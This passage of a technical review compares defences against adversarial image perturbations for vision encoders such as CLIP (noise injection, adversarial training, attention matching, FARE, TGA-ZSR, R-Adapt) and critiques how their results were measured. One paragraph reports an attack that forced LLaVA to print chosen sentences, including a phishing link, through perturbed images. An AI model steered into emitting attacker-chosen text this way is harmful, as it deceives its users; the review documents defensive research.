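The bound also requires a mask that doesn't depend on the image. The main text describes the mask this way, but in the appendix the masks start as attention maps computed from the features, with noise added afterwards. If the masks do depend on the features, the proof fails because the output is then a product of two quantities that both change with the image. Dot-product attention has no global bound for the same reason.

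On four kinds of medical image, Dhar and colleagues compared HyCAS, itself trained on attacked images, with ordinary adversarial training and with CTRW. "Attacked" means under AutoAttack at 8/255:

| Images | Clean, adversarial training | Clean, HyCAS | Attacked, adversarial training | Attacked, CTRW | Attacked, HyCAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 89.1% | 89.5% | 74.2% | 84.5% | 86.9% |
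| Colorectal tissue | 92.2% | 91.3% | 76.3% | 86.7% | 88.2% |
| Skin lesions | 75.2% | 74.6% | 54.2% | 63.3% | 65.8% |
| Retinas | 78.2% | 77.6% | 58.3% | 69.7% | 71.8% |

HyCAS beats ordinary adversarial training by 12 to 14 points. Its lead over CTRW is 1.5 to 2.5 points, which is no more than the standard deviation across five training runs.

HyCAS's large lead calls for some caution. An attack that lowers the adversarially trained network's accuracy by 15 points on chest X-rays lowers HyCAS's by less than 3. The attacker fitted each image to one fixed draw of the noise, so part of the difference may come from the noise changing afterwards. The results may also contain a clerical error, because HyCAS has exactly the same accuracies and standard deviations under plain PGD as under a stronger version of PGD on all four datasets, while most of the other methods' figures differ.

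The masks account for only part of the gain. In a test on CIFAR-10, adding the components one at a time raised accuracy under PGD from 57.5% to 70.1%, and the masks contributed the last 3.4 points. On a ResNet-50, the full defence also increases the time per image from 4.6 to 68.3 milliseconds and the number of parameters from 23 million to 103 million.

### Noise shaped by the damage

If nearly all of the independent noise falls in harmless directions, a designer can instead make the noise stronger in some directions than in others. For noise with covariance matrix C, the curvature penalty becomes ½ tr(HC), which penalizes curvature more in directions with more noise. Suppose the noise has an average variance of 1 over 100 directions. Concentrating all of it in the one direction that an attack uses makes the penalty on curvature there 100 times as large as it would be if the noise were spread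 evenly.

In *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) tested correlated noise, an idea they took from the brain, where responses to the same picture vary in correlated ways. They passed clean and modified images through a trained network, recorded the differences at one layer and calculated their covariance. They then added Gaussian noise with that covariance to the layer, froze the network up to that point and retrained the later layers on clean images.

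Their main experiments used a small convolutional network and Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale images of clothes. In the table, "full" noise has the complete covariance, "diagonal" noise keeps each feature's variance but drops the correlations, and "identity" noise is equally strong in every feature. Within each row, the three kinds have the same average variance. The attacks had a budget of 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 41/255.

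| Modification | Full | Diagonal | Identity | No noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 35% | 13% | 9% | 0% |
| AutoPGD (adjusts its own step size) | 33% | 8% | 4% | 0% |
| Square Attack | 75% | 71% | 59% | 6% |
| Motion blur | 64% | 29% | 29% | 30% |
| Elastic distortion | 77% | 79% | 79% | 79% |

Correlations in the noise matter against gradient-based attacks and blur, and unstructured noise did not help against blur. But these results make the benefit look more general than it is, because the covariance in each row came from the same kind of modification as the test. Noise shaped by one kind of blur or rotation gave little protection against other kinds of damage.

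Noise shaped by one attack worked about equally well against other attacks, and noise shaped by adding Gaussian noise to the images worked almost as well. Against AutoPGD at a budget of 0.04, noise shaped this second way gave 69% accuracy, compared with 72% for noise shaped by AutoPGD itself. At a budget of 0.18, it did better, with 33% compared with 25%. A developer may therefore not need attacked images to find a useful shape for the noise.

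Stronger noise helped against gradient-based attacks but lowered clean accuracy. It could also lower accuracy on images with ordinary damage. Under moderate motion blur, quadrupling the variance reduced accuracy from 70% to 64%. Noise worked best in early layers, and Li and colleagues likewise got better results by dropping more keys in early layers than in late ones. Adversarial training still protected more than noise did, with 74% accuracy under PGD at a budget of 0.1, compared with 57% for full noise.

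Preble and colleagues also tried the method on a vision transformer, a pretrained ViT-Tiny that they fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 to more than 98% accuracy. PGD attacks cut that accuracy to a few percent. They added the noise to the tokens after the first block, which is outside attention, but it still reached the queries, keys and values of the next layer. They averaged the differences over all tokens to get a single covariance matrix. This suits dense perturbations better than stickers, which change a few tokens a lot.

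The best average noise variance was 1 against attacks at 4/255 and 4 against attacks at 8/255. Clean accuracy fell as the noise grew stronger. At these settings, full noise gave significantly higher accuracy under attack than the simpler kinds. The comparison is based on four training runs per setting, and the researchers did not compare the method with adversarial training on this model. They mention adding noise inside the attention computation only as an idea for later work.

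### Noise on the image

Adding noise to the image itself requires no change to the encoder. In the clothes experiments, Gaussian input noise with a standard deviation of 0.45 protected about as well as structured noise against weak and moderate attacks, but less well against strong ones. Combining weaker input noise with structured noise worked better than either alone.

The price is clean accuracy. Dhar and colleagues measured it for randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a majority vote, and for HyCAS with the same noise on its input. These are accuracies without an attack for three noise levels σ:

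| Images | Method | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Smoothing | 75.3% | 65.2% | not given |
| CIFAR-10 | HyCAS | 85.4% | 80.7% | not given |
| ImageNet | Smoothing | 67.1% | 57.3% | not given |
| ImageNet | HyCAS | 72.3% | 69.2% | not given |
| Chest X-rays | Smoothing | 77.4% | 73.3% | 66.4% |
| Chest X-rays | HyCAS | 81.6% | 76.2% | 71.7% |
| Skin lesions | Smoothing | 94.6% | 89.3% | 84.7% |
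| Skin lesions | HyCAS | 97.2% | 93.1% | 88.2% |

On chest X-rays, HyCAS misclassifies 18.4% of unmodified images at σ = 0.25 and 28.3% at σ = 1. The paper calls the loss from stronger noise negligible at small perturbations, but few hospitals would consider an increase of 9.9 percentage points negligible.

A pretrained encoder can tolerate a lot of noise without retraining. In *Beyond False Stability*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) attacked a large CLIP encoder with 100 steps of PGD at 4/255, which reduced average accuracy over eight datasets from 76.1% to 0.01%. Adding random noise of the same size as the attack did not help, but randomly changing every pixel value by up to 48/255 raised accuracy on the attacked images to 60.5% and lowered accuracy on clean images to about 65.5%.

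The recovery must come from the encoder's nonlinearity, because in a linear model the effects of the noise and the attack would add up, and the attack's effect would remain. The attack depends on a precise combination of pixel values, and strong noise destroys that combination before it destroys the picture. Malik and colleagues describe attacked images as sitting in small, fragile regions of the encoder's output space.

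They use this fragility to avoid altering clean images. The encoder processes each image once as it is and once with noise of up to 24/255. The defence is applied only if the two output vectors are far apart; otherwise the original prediction is kept. This leaves about 90% of clean images unchanged. In the best version with uniform noise, the defence averages the vectors of ten noisy copies and moves the image's own vector towards that average and past it. Accuracy was 72.9% on clean images and 72.6% on attacked images. Without the check, it was 55.2% on clean images and 73.9% on attacked images.

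In the main tests, the attacker targeted the plain encoder and didn't know about the noise. The results therefore show that strong noise can undo an existing attack, but not that it prevents an attacker from finding one that survives noise. The check also fails on FARE, the adversarially trained CLIP encoder, because noise moves the vectors of its clean and attacked images about equally far.

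## Adversarial training, attention-matching penalties and the loss of clean accuracy

Random noise rarely points in the direction an attacker would choose. Adversarial training uses the attack itself in place of noise. It looks for network weights θ that solve

min over θ of E[ max over δ of L(θ; x + δ, y) ], with every entry of δ between −ε and ε

where x is an image, y its correct label, L the loss, and E the average over the training images. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, which is to find the most harmful perturbation for the current weights. The outer minimum is the developer's, which is to find weights that keep the loss low even then.

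In each training step, the program first holds the weights fixed and searches for a harmful perturbation of each image, for example with ten steps of PGD. It then holds those perturbations fixed and adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images.

For the next batch of images, the program computes new perturbations using the updated weights. If it reused old perturbations, the network could learn to resist only those. Each attack step requires a forward and a backward pass through the network, so this training step requires eleven pairs of passes instead of the usual one.

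### Why clean accuracy falls

Suppose that, on a brightness scale from 0 to 255, cat pictures are on average one step brighter than a reference at each of 10,000 pixel values, and dog pictures are one step darker. Each value also varies independently with a standard deviation of 50 steps. A single value is almost useless for telling the animals apart, but the average difference from the reference across all 10,000 values has a standard deviation of only half a step, so its sign identifies the animal 97.7% of the time. If an attacker moves every value two steps toward the other animal, the sign usually reverses and accuracy falls to 2.3%.

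Suppose also that the shape of the ears identifies the animal in 90% of pictures, and that no two-step change can alter that shape. A model trained in the ordinary way will rely mostly on brightness. A model trained adversarially at 2/255 will rely on the ears, and its accuracy will be 90% with or without an attack.

Clean accuracy and robustness conflict in this example because the best clean classifier uses a feature that the attacker controls. The conflict could shrink if the network also learned to recognise muzzles and tails, since it could then exceed 90% accuracy without becoming easier to attack. This is one reason to expect larger models and more data to help.

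### Pulling the attention maps together

The adversarial loss depends only on the network's output. An attention-matching penalty also compares what happens inside, by pulling the attention map of the attacked image towards that of the clean one. Sahu and Goyal (2021), in *Enhancing Transformer for Video Understanding Using Gated Multi-Level Attention*, trained a video classifier with the loss

L(x) + α L(x + δ) + β D(A, A′)

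where A and A′ are the clean and attacked attention maps, each averaged over the heads. They tried two versions of the distance D. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of all squared differences between the maps' entries. The Jensen–Shannon divergence treats two matching rows p and q as probability distributions and compares both with their average m:

JS(p, q) = ½ Σ pⱼ ln(pⱼ/mⱼ) + ½ Σ qⱼ ln(qⱼ/mⱼ)

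The divergence is 0 for identical rows and about 0.69 for rows with no overlap. If an attack changes a token's attention to two frames from 90% and 10% to 10% and 90%, the Frobenius norm for that row is 1.13 and the divergence is 0.37. Because the attention maps are averaged over heads, an attack that shifts two heads by equal amounts in opposite directions changes neither measure.

The choice of distance hardly mattered on clean videos. The classifier's global average precision, which measures how well it ranks the correct topics of YouTube videos, was 92.60 with the Frobenius norm, 92.56 with the divergence and 92.49 with neither. *Can't Fool Me* (Choudhary, Goyal and Sahu, 2021) reports the ablation under attack, which used the Frobenius norm and a plainer transformer.

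| Training | All videos, clean | All videos, attacked | Arts and entertainment, attacked | Finance, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.0 | 72.9 | 74.9 | 54.5 |
| Adversarial | 92.4 | 82.0 | 84.4 | 65.1 |
| Adversarial with attention matching | 92.0 | 91.0 | 88.5 | 71.5 |

The attention term improves on adversarial training by 4 to 9 points and barely lowers accuracy on clean videos. But this setting is easier than defending an image encoder against PGD. The model has one attention layer for pictures and one for sound, and its inputs are vectors already extracted by other networks. The attacker changes those vectors, not the pixels, in a single gradient step, the same attack used in training. Networks can learn to defeat one-step attacks by distorting the gradient. Choudhary and colleagues also ran DeepFool, which searches in several steps for the smallest change that alters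 the prediction. It needed larger changes against the attention-matched model, which is somewhat reassuring, although DeepFool also follows gradients.

The network can also easily satisfy the penalty by flattening both attention maps, since two perfectly even maps are identical. Something like this seems to have happened, because the largest attention on any frame fell about tenfold in the example that Choudhary and colleagues show. They consider the smoother attention a benefit for video. It could also explain much of the robustness, in which case a penalty that spreads attention without using attacked images might work as well, though neither paper tests this.

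### TeCoA and FARE

Most work on robust encoders now starts from CLIP and fine-tunes it briefly on attacked images. TeCoA (text-guided contrastive adversarial training) uses labeled images for this. It compares each attacked image's vector with the vectors of phrases for the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and trains the encoder to give the correct phrase the highest similarity.

Schlarmann and colleagues identify two problems with this. The training protects only the similarities to those 1,000 phrases, so the encoder can distort everything else. It also ignores the length of the image vector, because the similarity depends only on the vector's direction, but length matters when the vector is passed to a language model such as the one in LLaVA. In *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) add that robustness drops when an attacker targets a broader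 class, such as "mammal" instead of "cat".

FARE, Schlarmann and colleagues' alternative, uses neither labels nor text. Its loss for an image x is

max over δ of ‖φ(x + δ) − φ₀(x)‖²

where φ is the encoder in training and φ₀ the original CLIP encoder. The attacked image must end up where CLIP would have put the clean one. They prove that this also protects comparisons with text: the cosine similarity to any phrase changes by at most 2/‖φ₀(x)‖ times the distance between the new and the old vector of the same image. If the old vector has length 10 and the new one lies 0.5 away, no similarity can change by more than 0.1.

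The table gives their average accuracies for the Large CLIP encoder on 13 datasets not used in fine-tuning. The attacks are two versions of PGD from AutoAttack.

| Encoder | Clean | Attacked at 2/255 | Attacked at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 73.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA, trained at 2/255 | 60.0% | 43.6% | 27.0% |
| FARE, trained at 2/255 | 67.0% | 43.1% | 20.5% |
| TeCoA, trained at 4/255 | 54.2% | 42.3% | 31.9% |
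| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 61.1% | 45.9% | 32.4% |

At matched budgets the two methods are about equally robust, but FARE's clean accuracy is 7 points higher. FARE's half-point lead in robust accuracy at 4/255 comes entirely from a two-class set of tissue images, on which both encoders are presumably guessing, since they score 50% even without an attack. Both methods reduce clean accuracy on satellite photographs from 62.6% to about 26%, even with training at 2/255.

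These encoders do stop the kind of attack Pathade worries about. Schlarmann and colleagues tried to make LLaVA print one of six chosen sentences, including a phishing link, by running a PGD-type attack for 10,000 steps at 4/255. All 150 attempts worked with the original CLIP, and none worked with either encoder trained at 4/255. None of the attention changes described in the earlier sections has a comparable result.

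### Text-guided attention

Yu, Zhang and Xu (2024), in *Text-Guided Attention is All You Need for Zero-Shot Robustness*, brought attention matching to CLIP. Their method, TGA-ZSR, doesn't use the attention weights of any layer. It multiplies each patch's final vector by the vector of the correct class's phrase, which gives a map of where the image resembles the text. On attacked images this map often shifts to the background or to another object. The loss is

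L(x + δ) + α‖M(x + δ) − M₀(x)‖ + β‖M(x) − M₀(x)‖

where M is the map from the encoder in training and M₀ the map from the original CLIP. The α term pulls the attacked image's map towards the original clean one, and the β term keeps the clean map where it was. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned a Base CLIP encoder on Tiny ImageNet at 1/255 and averaged the accuracy over 16 datasets, with 100 steps of PGD as the attack:

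| Training | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|
| None (original CLIP) | 64.4% | 4.9% |
| Adversarial training alone | 45.0% | 29.5% |
| With the α term | 50.0% | 31.7% |
| With both terms | 56.5% | 42.0% |

Matching the attention maps of attacked images to those of clean images adds only 2.3 points of robust accuracy. The β term adds another 10.3 points, although it uses no attacked images. It probably helps mainly by keeping the encoder close to the original CLIP, as FARE does. Each entry of the map measures a patch's vector along one direction, so matching the maps also matches part of the features.

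In another experiment, they replaced the text-guided map with Grad-CAM, a standard method for highlighting the image regions that most influence a prediction. Accuracy was 45.0% on clean images and 29.5% under attack, the same as adversarial training with no map. This also suggests that the improvement from the text-guided map didn't come from keeping the encoder's focus on the same regions.

The gain also shrinks under a stronger attack. TGA-ZSR leads plain adversarial fine-tuning by 13.3 points under PGD but only 2.6 under AutoAttack (30.9% against 28.3%). PMG-AFT, which keeps the encoder's predictions close to the original CLIP's, reaches 30.8% with no attention term. Yu and colleagues lowered β from 0.05 to 0.009 for TGA-ZSR's AutoAttack test, so its 30.9% comes from a different model than the one with 56% clean accuracy. They acknowledge that the improvement under AutoAttack is limited.

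*Attention-Guided Hierarchical Defense for Multimodal Attacks in Vision-Language Models* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to attacks that change the text as well as the image. Its method, AGH-MAT, adds a second map, showing which words match the image, and aligns both maps between clean and attacked inputs, again using the original CLIP as an anchor. Another module uses self-attention and merges maps from shallow and deep layers into one. *Stabilizing Cross-Modal Bidirectional Attribution* reports that changing only the image also changes which words influence the decision, which supports aligning both maps.

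*AdPO* (Liu, Gui and colleagues, 2026) compared these encoders, all trained at 2/255, inside LLaVA. The scores below are rounded averages over two captioning and two question-answering tasks.

| Encoder | Clean | Attacked at 2/255 | Attacked at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 76 | 2 | 1 |
| TeCoA | 62 | 28 | 19 |
| FARE | 71 | 33 | 20 |
| TGA-ZSR | 69 | 33 | 20 |
| AGH-MAT | 71 | 35 | 21 |
| AdPO | 75 | 46 | 33 |

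Both attention methods score within two points of FARE, which has no attention term. AdPO, Liu and colleagues' own method, trains the encoder inside a small vision-language model, making the model's answer to the clean image more probable and its answer to the attacked image less probable. AdPO appears to do much better on both clean and attacked images, but the comparison may not be even. The figures for CLIP, TeCoA and FARE are identical to those Schlarmann and colleagues published. Schlarmann and colleagues ended their attack with a round at higher numerical precision and added targeted attacks on the question-answering tasks, and Liu and colleagues describe neither step.

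AdPO's clean results are less open to doubt. On questions about text in images, the newer model Qwen2.5-VL scored 79.3 with its original encoder, 65.1 after FARE and 79.2 after AdPO. FARE harms that model most on these questions, and the AdPO result shows that the loss is avoidable.

### How much of the loss is forgetting

The earlier example of brightness and ears explains only part of the loss of clean accuracy in these encoders. Training the Large CLIP encoder with TeCoA at 2/255 raised its clean accuracy on ImageNet from 74.9% to 80.2% but lowered its average on other datasets by 13 points. If the encoder had only stopped using fragile features, it would probably have lost accuracy on ImageNet too.

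Yu and colleagues ran a control that separates the effect of adversarial attacks from that of fine-tuning itself. Fine-tuning CLIP on unmodified Tiny ImageNet images lowered its average clean accuracy from 64.4% to 54.4%, while adversarial fine-tuning with the same loss function lowered it to 43.4%. Nearly half of the 21-point drop therefore comes from fine-tuning on a narrow set of images, and a developer could avoid that half without giving up any robustness.

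Newer methods mostly differ in how they keep the encoder close to the original. *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* describes this in terms of drift, the difference Δ between the new encoder's vector for the attacked image and the original encoder's vector for the clean one. Drift changes the image's similarity to a phrase with vector s by s·Δ. FARE penalises drift equally in all directions, including those at right angles to every phrase vector, where drift doesn't affect similarity. PMG-AFT penalises drift only along the differences between the candidate phrases' vectors, so it may miss distinctions that a later task needs.

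TRAG, the paper's proposed method, makes small changes to the word vectors of known phrases and records how the text encoder's output moves. It then penalises drift in each direction in proportion to how far the output typically moves in that direction. The paper proves that this is the best way to divide a fixed total penalty to keep the average worst-case change in similarity small.

The following results are averages over 16 datasets for the Base CLIP encoder with 32-pixel patches, fine-tuned on ImageNet. The training and test budgets are the same, and each cell shows clean accuracy, then accuracy under attack. AGFT trains on softened versions of the original CLIP's predictions instead of the labels. The original encoder's clean accuracy is 65.6%.

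| Method | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 56.3% / 38.4% | 49.2% / 26.3% | 37.5% / 14.0% |
| TGA-ZSR | 58.4% / 37.7% | 52.6% / 29.3% | 43.9% / 18.7% |
| FARE | 61.9% / 38.7% | 57.1% / 29.3% | 47.7% / 17.9% |
| PMG-AFT | 59.6% / 42.7% | 54.1% / 32.0% | 42.0% / 17.6% |
| AGFT | 60.9% / 43.2% | 56.4% / 33.6% | 49.0% / 21.4% |
| TRAG | 63.7% / 44.4% | 59.6% / 35.1% | 54.6% / 22.2% |

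The large lead over TeCoA that TGA-ZSR's own paper reports at 1/255 disappears in this comparison, but at higher attack budgets TGA-ZSR is 3 to 5 points more robust than TeCoA. FARE is within a point of TGA-ZSR under attack and keeps about 4 points more clean accuracy. TRAG improves on TeCoA in both clean and robust accuracy at every budget, so the older trade-off between the two was partly due to the method. However, the average includes ImageNet, on which the encoders were trained. At 2/255, ImageNet alone accounts for more than a third of TRAG's lead over FARE on clean images and more than a third of its lead over AGFT under attack.

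Using a larger encoder doesn't reliably reduce the loss of clean accuracy. In *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (2026), fine-tuning with FARE lowered accuracy on general objects by 17 points for the Base encoder and only 8 for the Large encoder. On fine-grained categories, such as breeds or car models, accuracy fell by 19 points for the Base encoder and 20 for the Large encoder.

### Adversarial pretraining

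All of these methods try to repair a fragile encoder while changing it as little as possible. The alternative is to include attacks in the original training on image-text pairs. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) put encoders trained this way, called AdvXLCLIP, into LLaVA. They then trained the projector and the language model as usual, so that the language model could adapt to the new vectors.

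The table shows averages over two captioning tasks, except in the last column, which shows accuracy on questions about text in clean images. The attack at 8/255 is the stronger of the two. It tries several correct captions as targets, then repeats the attack at higher precision on the images where it failed.

| Encoder | Captions, clean | Captions, 4/255 | Captions, 8/255, stronger attack | Reading text, clean |
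|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, Large | 100.3 | 9.6 | 1.1 | 42.9% |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 87.6 | 55.0 | 13.0 | 31.0% |
| AdvXLCLIP, Large | 96.1 | 81.5 | 41.6 | 39.0% |
| AdvXLCLIP, Huge | 100.0 | 86.8 | 44.2 | 42.3% |

The AdvXLCLIP results are the best evidence that the conflict between robustness and clean accuracy can shrink. The Large AdvXLCLIP encoder has the same architecture as CLIP's, loses a third as much as FARE on clean captions, and scores three times as high under the stronger attack. The Huge version almost matches the original CLIP on clean images, but it is a bigger network, and a Huge encoder without adversarial training might have done better. AdPO kept little of its advantage under the stronger attack, and Malik and colleagues describe AdPO and FARE as similarly limited under it.

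The kind of training data also matters. A Base encoder adversarially trained on ImageNet alone scored 54.3 on clean captions and 7.3 under the stronger attack, worse than FARE on both. Its smaller size may explain part of the gap, but ImageNet's labels also contain much less language than web captions do.

Malik and colleagues then tried adversarial training on LLaVA as a whole. With the ordinary CLIP encoder, this lowered the clean caption score from 100.3 to 54.8 and left no robustness under the stronger attack. By default, the training updates only the projector and the language model, so both had to learn from encoder vectors that an attacker could change almost arbitrarily. With the Large AdvXLCLIP encoder, the same training raised the caption score under attack from 41.6 to 43.5 and question-answering accuracy under attack from 25.9% to 30.2%, but the clean scores fell by 4.0 and 2.5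 points respectively. Updating the encoder too reduced the caption score under attack to 35.1, apparently because it damaged the features that pretraining had made robust.

### The cost in computation

Fine-tuning takes little compute compared with pretraining. FARE goes through ImageNet's 1.28 million images twice, with ten attack steps per image each time, which comes to about 28 million passes through the encoder. CLIP's pretraining took 12.8 billion passes, so FARE adds about 0.2%.

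Training TGA-ZSR took three to four hours on one consumer graphics card. Its attention maps make each round of training take 73% longer than TeCoA's and use 65% more memory. PMG-AFT, which has no attention maps, takes nearly as long as TGA-ZSR. None of these methods slows down the encoder once it is trained.

Adversarial pretraining takes far more compute, because every attack step adds another pass for every image. Even a single-step attack would double the compute needed to train CLIP from scratch. But the AdvXLCLIP encoders are publicly available, so a developer who uses one only has to train the projector and the language model around it.

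## Making the first layers respond less to fine detail

Fine-tuning on attacked images changes every layer of an encoder, and some of those changes may reduce clean accuracy without adding robustness. Nie and colleagues tried to find out which changes matter by moving parts of hardened CLIP encoders into the original encoder.

### Swapping modules

Researchers replaced the original CLIP encoder's modules with FARE's, one after another, starting at the input. After each replacement, they measured accuracy on Caltech256 images attacked at a strength of 4/255. Replacing the embedding layer, the learned matrix that turns each square's pixels into a patch token, raised accuracy from zero to 55.0%. Replacing the first attention module as well raised it to 80.7%, and replacing the remaining modules added little. The pattern was the same with TeCoA's modules and on four other datasets.

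Swapping in more of the deeper layers lowered both clean and robust accuracy on photographs of flowers, which FARE's training on ImageNet did not specifically cover. This suggests that FARE's changes to these layers mostly fit the encoder to ImageNet, which agrees with the evidence that much of the lost clean accuracy is due to forgetting.

Nie and colleagues also compared the layers using centred kernel alignment, a score that is high when two layers represent the same pairs of images as similar. The first block of the hardened encoders resembled no layer of the original. The original's first block was most like the hardened encoders' third to sixth blocks, so the hardened encoders may begin ordinary feature extraction a few layers later.

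Earlier work on convolutional networks partly supports this approach. *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks* (2021) took adversarially trained networks and retrained selected layers on clean images. On CIFAR-10, retraining only the first two modules destroyed the networks' robustness but barely changed clean accuracy. But on ImageNet, the later modules mattered more.

*Mechanistic Understandings of Representation Vulnerabilities and Engineering Robust Vision Transformers* reports that neutralising the attack's effects in only the first layer of vision transformers restored high accuracy, while neutralising them in only the last layers left accuracy near zero. This is weaker evidence than the result of a module swap, because any network will work well if its later layers receive nearly clean vectors.

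### Smoother filters and a nearly constant output

The embedding layer computes each number in a patch token as a weighted sum of pixel values. Suppose an attacker changes four neighbouring pixels by +4, −4, +4 and −4. If their weights are 1, 1, 1 and 1, the sum doesn't change, but if they are 1, −1, 1 and −1, it changes by 16. Smooth weights therefore cancel out rapid alternation between pixels (high-frequency detail), but they still respond fully if the attacker raises all four pixels together.

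Nie and colleagues compared the embedding layer weights of FARE and CLIP using a Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into waves of different frequencies. FARE's weights were stronger than CLIP's at low frequencies and mostly unchanged or weaker at high ones, so its embedding layer acts partly as a low-pass filter.

The first attention block had changed more. For two unrelated photographs, the cosine similarity of its outputs was 0.37 in CLIP, 0.98 in TeCoA and 0.985 in FARE. If the two outputs have equal length, these similarities mean that they differ by 112% of that length in CLIP and 17% in FARE. In FARE, even a plain white image and a photograph produced nearly the same output, with a similarity of 0.95.

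An encoder with such a block can still recognise things because a transformer layer adds the attention output to each token instead of replacing the token. This addition, called a residual connection, carries the image's content to the later layers. A nearly constant attention output carries little of a perturbation, so the attack also has to reach those layers through the residual connection.

Nie and colleagues add that the block attends mainly to white regions, where a change of a few brightness steps is small relative to 255. This part of the explanation is doubtful because the embedding layer is linear, so the same pixel change shifts the token equally whether the square is white or grey. White pixels do have one advantage, since an attacker can only darken them.

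### R-Adapt

R-Adapt imitates both changes without altering CLIP's weights. Its Gaussian input filter splits the whole image into waves and multiplies each one by

exp(−D²/2D₀²)

where D is the wave's frequency, measured in cycles across the image, and D₀ is usually 40. In an image 224 pixels wide, the filter keeps 97% of a wave's strength at 10 cycles, 61% at 40 and 14% at 80. At 112 cycles, where neighbouring pixels alternate, it keeps 2%.

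The filter removes little from photographs because most of their energy is at low frequencies. If a perturbation has equal energy at every frequency, the filter removes 90% of that energy and leaves about a third of the typical pixel change. An attack at 4/255 would then be roughly as strong as one at 1.3/255. An attacker who fits the perturbation to the filtered encoder can still defeat CLIP at that strength, since CLIP's accuracy under PGD is only 1.6% at 1/255.

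*Contrastive Spectral Rectification*, which has the same first author, gives a reason to expect some lasting benefit from the filter. Attacks confined to low frequencies needed a budget of 16/255 to match the damage of high-frequency attacks at 2/255, and they left visible waves in the picture. But R-Adapt's filter doesn't confine an attacker to the lowest frequencies, because it still passes a third of a wave's strength at 60 cycles. Smooth colour changes also get through, and they reduced the ImageNet accuracy of *Contrastive Spectral Rectification*'s own filter-based defence from 62.5% to 3.7%.

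The other half of R-Adapt changes the output h of the first attention module to

αA + βh

where A is a fixed matrix, the "anchor", with one vector for each token. There are three ways to obtain it:

- The training-free version records the output of CLIP's own first attention module for a white image, and uses α = 1.2 and β = −0.8.
- The model-guided version records the same output in a hardened encoder such as FARE, and uses α = 1.2 and β = 0. The first attention module then has no influence at all, so the encoder could skip it.
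- R-Adapt+ starts from CLIP's output for the white image and trains the anchor on 2,000 attacked ImageNet images, with α = 0.8 and β = 0.2.

Suppose an attack raises one entry of h from 1.0 to 1.5. With R-Adapt+, the corresponding entry of the new output rises by 0.1. With the model-guided version it doesn't change, and with the training-free version it falls by 0.4.

The ablation below shows clean accuracy, then accuracy under attack at 4/255:

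| Dataset | Neither | Anchor only | Filter only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech256 | 88.1% / 0.0% | 88.3% / 44.2% | 87.3% / 57.5% | 86.9% / 82.5% |
| Food101 | 90.8% / 0.0% | 84.1% / 16.3% | 85.8% / 30.3% | 80.6% / 71.3% |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 66.8% / 0.0% | 67.2% / 17.6% | 64.9% / 27.9% | 65.9% / 58.2% |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 54.8% / 0.0% | 42.2% / 1.8% | 52.0% / 16.8% | 46.2% / 36.7% |

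On Food101, the combination reaches 71.3%, far more than the 46.6 points the two parts add separately. Nie and colleagues attribute this to the residual connection, which bypasses attention. The anchor blocks the attack's path through attention and the filter cleans the signal in the residual connection, so an attack can still get through if only one of them is used.

Clean accuracy falls by only about 1 point on Caltech256 and SUN397, but by 10.2 points on Food101 and 8.6 on EuroSAT. Classifying dishes and satellite images may depend more on texture, which the filter and the anchor both suppress. On EuroSAT, most of the loss comes from the anchor.

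R-Adapt+ loses an average of 2.8 points of clean accuracy across 16 datasets. The table gives these averages, with FARE and TeCoA trained at 4/255. APGD is AutoAttack's version of PGD.

| Encoder | Clean | APGD, 1/255 | APGD, 2/255 | APGD, 4/255 | PGD, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 69.8% | 1.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA | 49.6% | 48.8% | 48.7% | 48.2% | 48.4% |
| FARE | 56.2% | 54.6% | 53.3% | 52.8% | 53.7% |
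| R-Adapt, training-free | 66.2% | 58.8% | 54.1% | 48.4% | 39.2% |
| R-Adapt, FARE's anchor | 64.5% | 60.3% | 58.3% | 55.6% | 53.8% |
| R-Adapt+ | 67.0% | 63.1% | 60.5% | 57.2% | 53.5% |

In the reported results, training one matrix on 2,000 images beats fine-tuning the whole encoder on 1.28 million, by 10.8 points on clean images and 4.4 points under APGD at 4/255. Nie and colleagues label the 57.2% an AutoAttack result, but it comes from APGD alone. Under plain PGD at the same budget, R-Adapt+ and FARE are level.

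### Which encoder did the attacks target?

FARE's results in this table are implausibly good. Its accuracy under APGD falls only from 54.6% to 52.8% as the attack budget grows fourfold. When Schlarmann and colleagues attacked FARE with APGD, its average accuracy fell from 61.1% on clean images to 32.4% at 4/255.

Neither the choice of datasets nor the size of the encoder explains the difference. On the twelve datasets that both papers use, Schlarmann and colleagues' figures for FARE average 60.7% on clean images and 32.0% at 4/255. They tested the Large encoder, and the R-Adapt results appear to be for the same size, since the paper's 69.8% average for undefended CLIP matches the Large encoder's average on the same 16 datasets in *Contrastive Spectral Rectification*.

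A weak attack is also an unlikely explanation, because the same attack reduced CLIP's score to zero. The results would make sense if Nie and colleagues had generated the attacked images once, on the original CLIP, and shown them to every encoder. Schlarmann and colleagues tested FARE this way. They attacked LLaVA at 4/255 while it used its original CLIP encoder, then gave the same images to LLaVA with FARE. Its captions scored 105.3, about the same as on clean images (102.4). When they attacked the version with FARE directly, the score fell to 40.9.

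Nie and colleagues don't state which encoder they generated the attacks on, and their code repository, *R-Adapt*, contains only a notice that the code is "coming soon". The evidence is indirect, but several details suggest the same answer.

- *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* contains the same flat results for FARE and TeCoA, and some accuracies rise under attack. On aircraft, TeCoA goes from 5.2% to 7.9% and the paper's own defence from 22.7% to 31.2%. An attack fitted to the encoder under test should not improve its accuracy.
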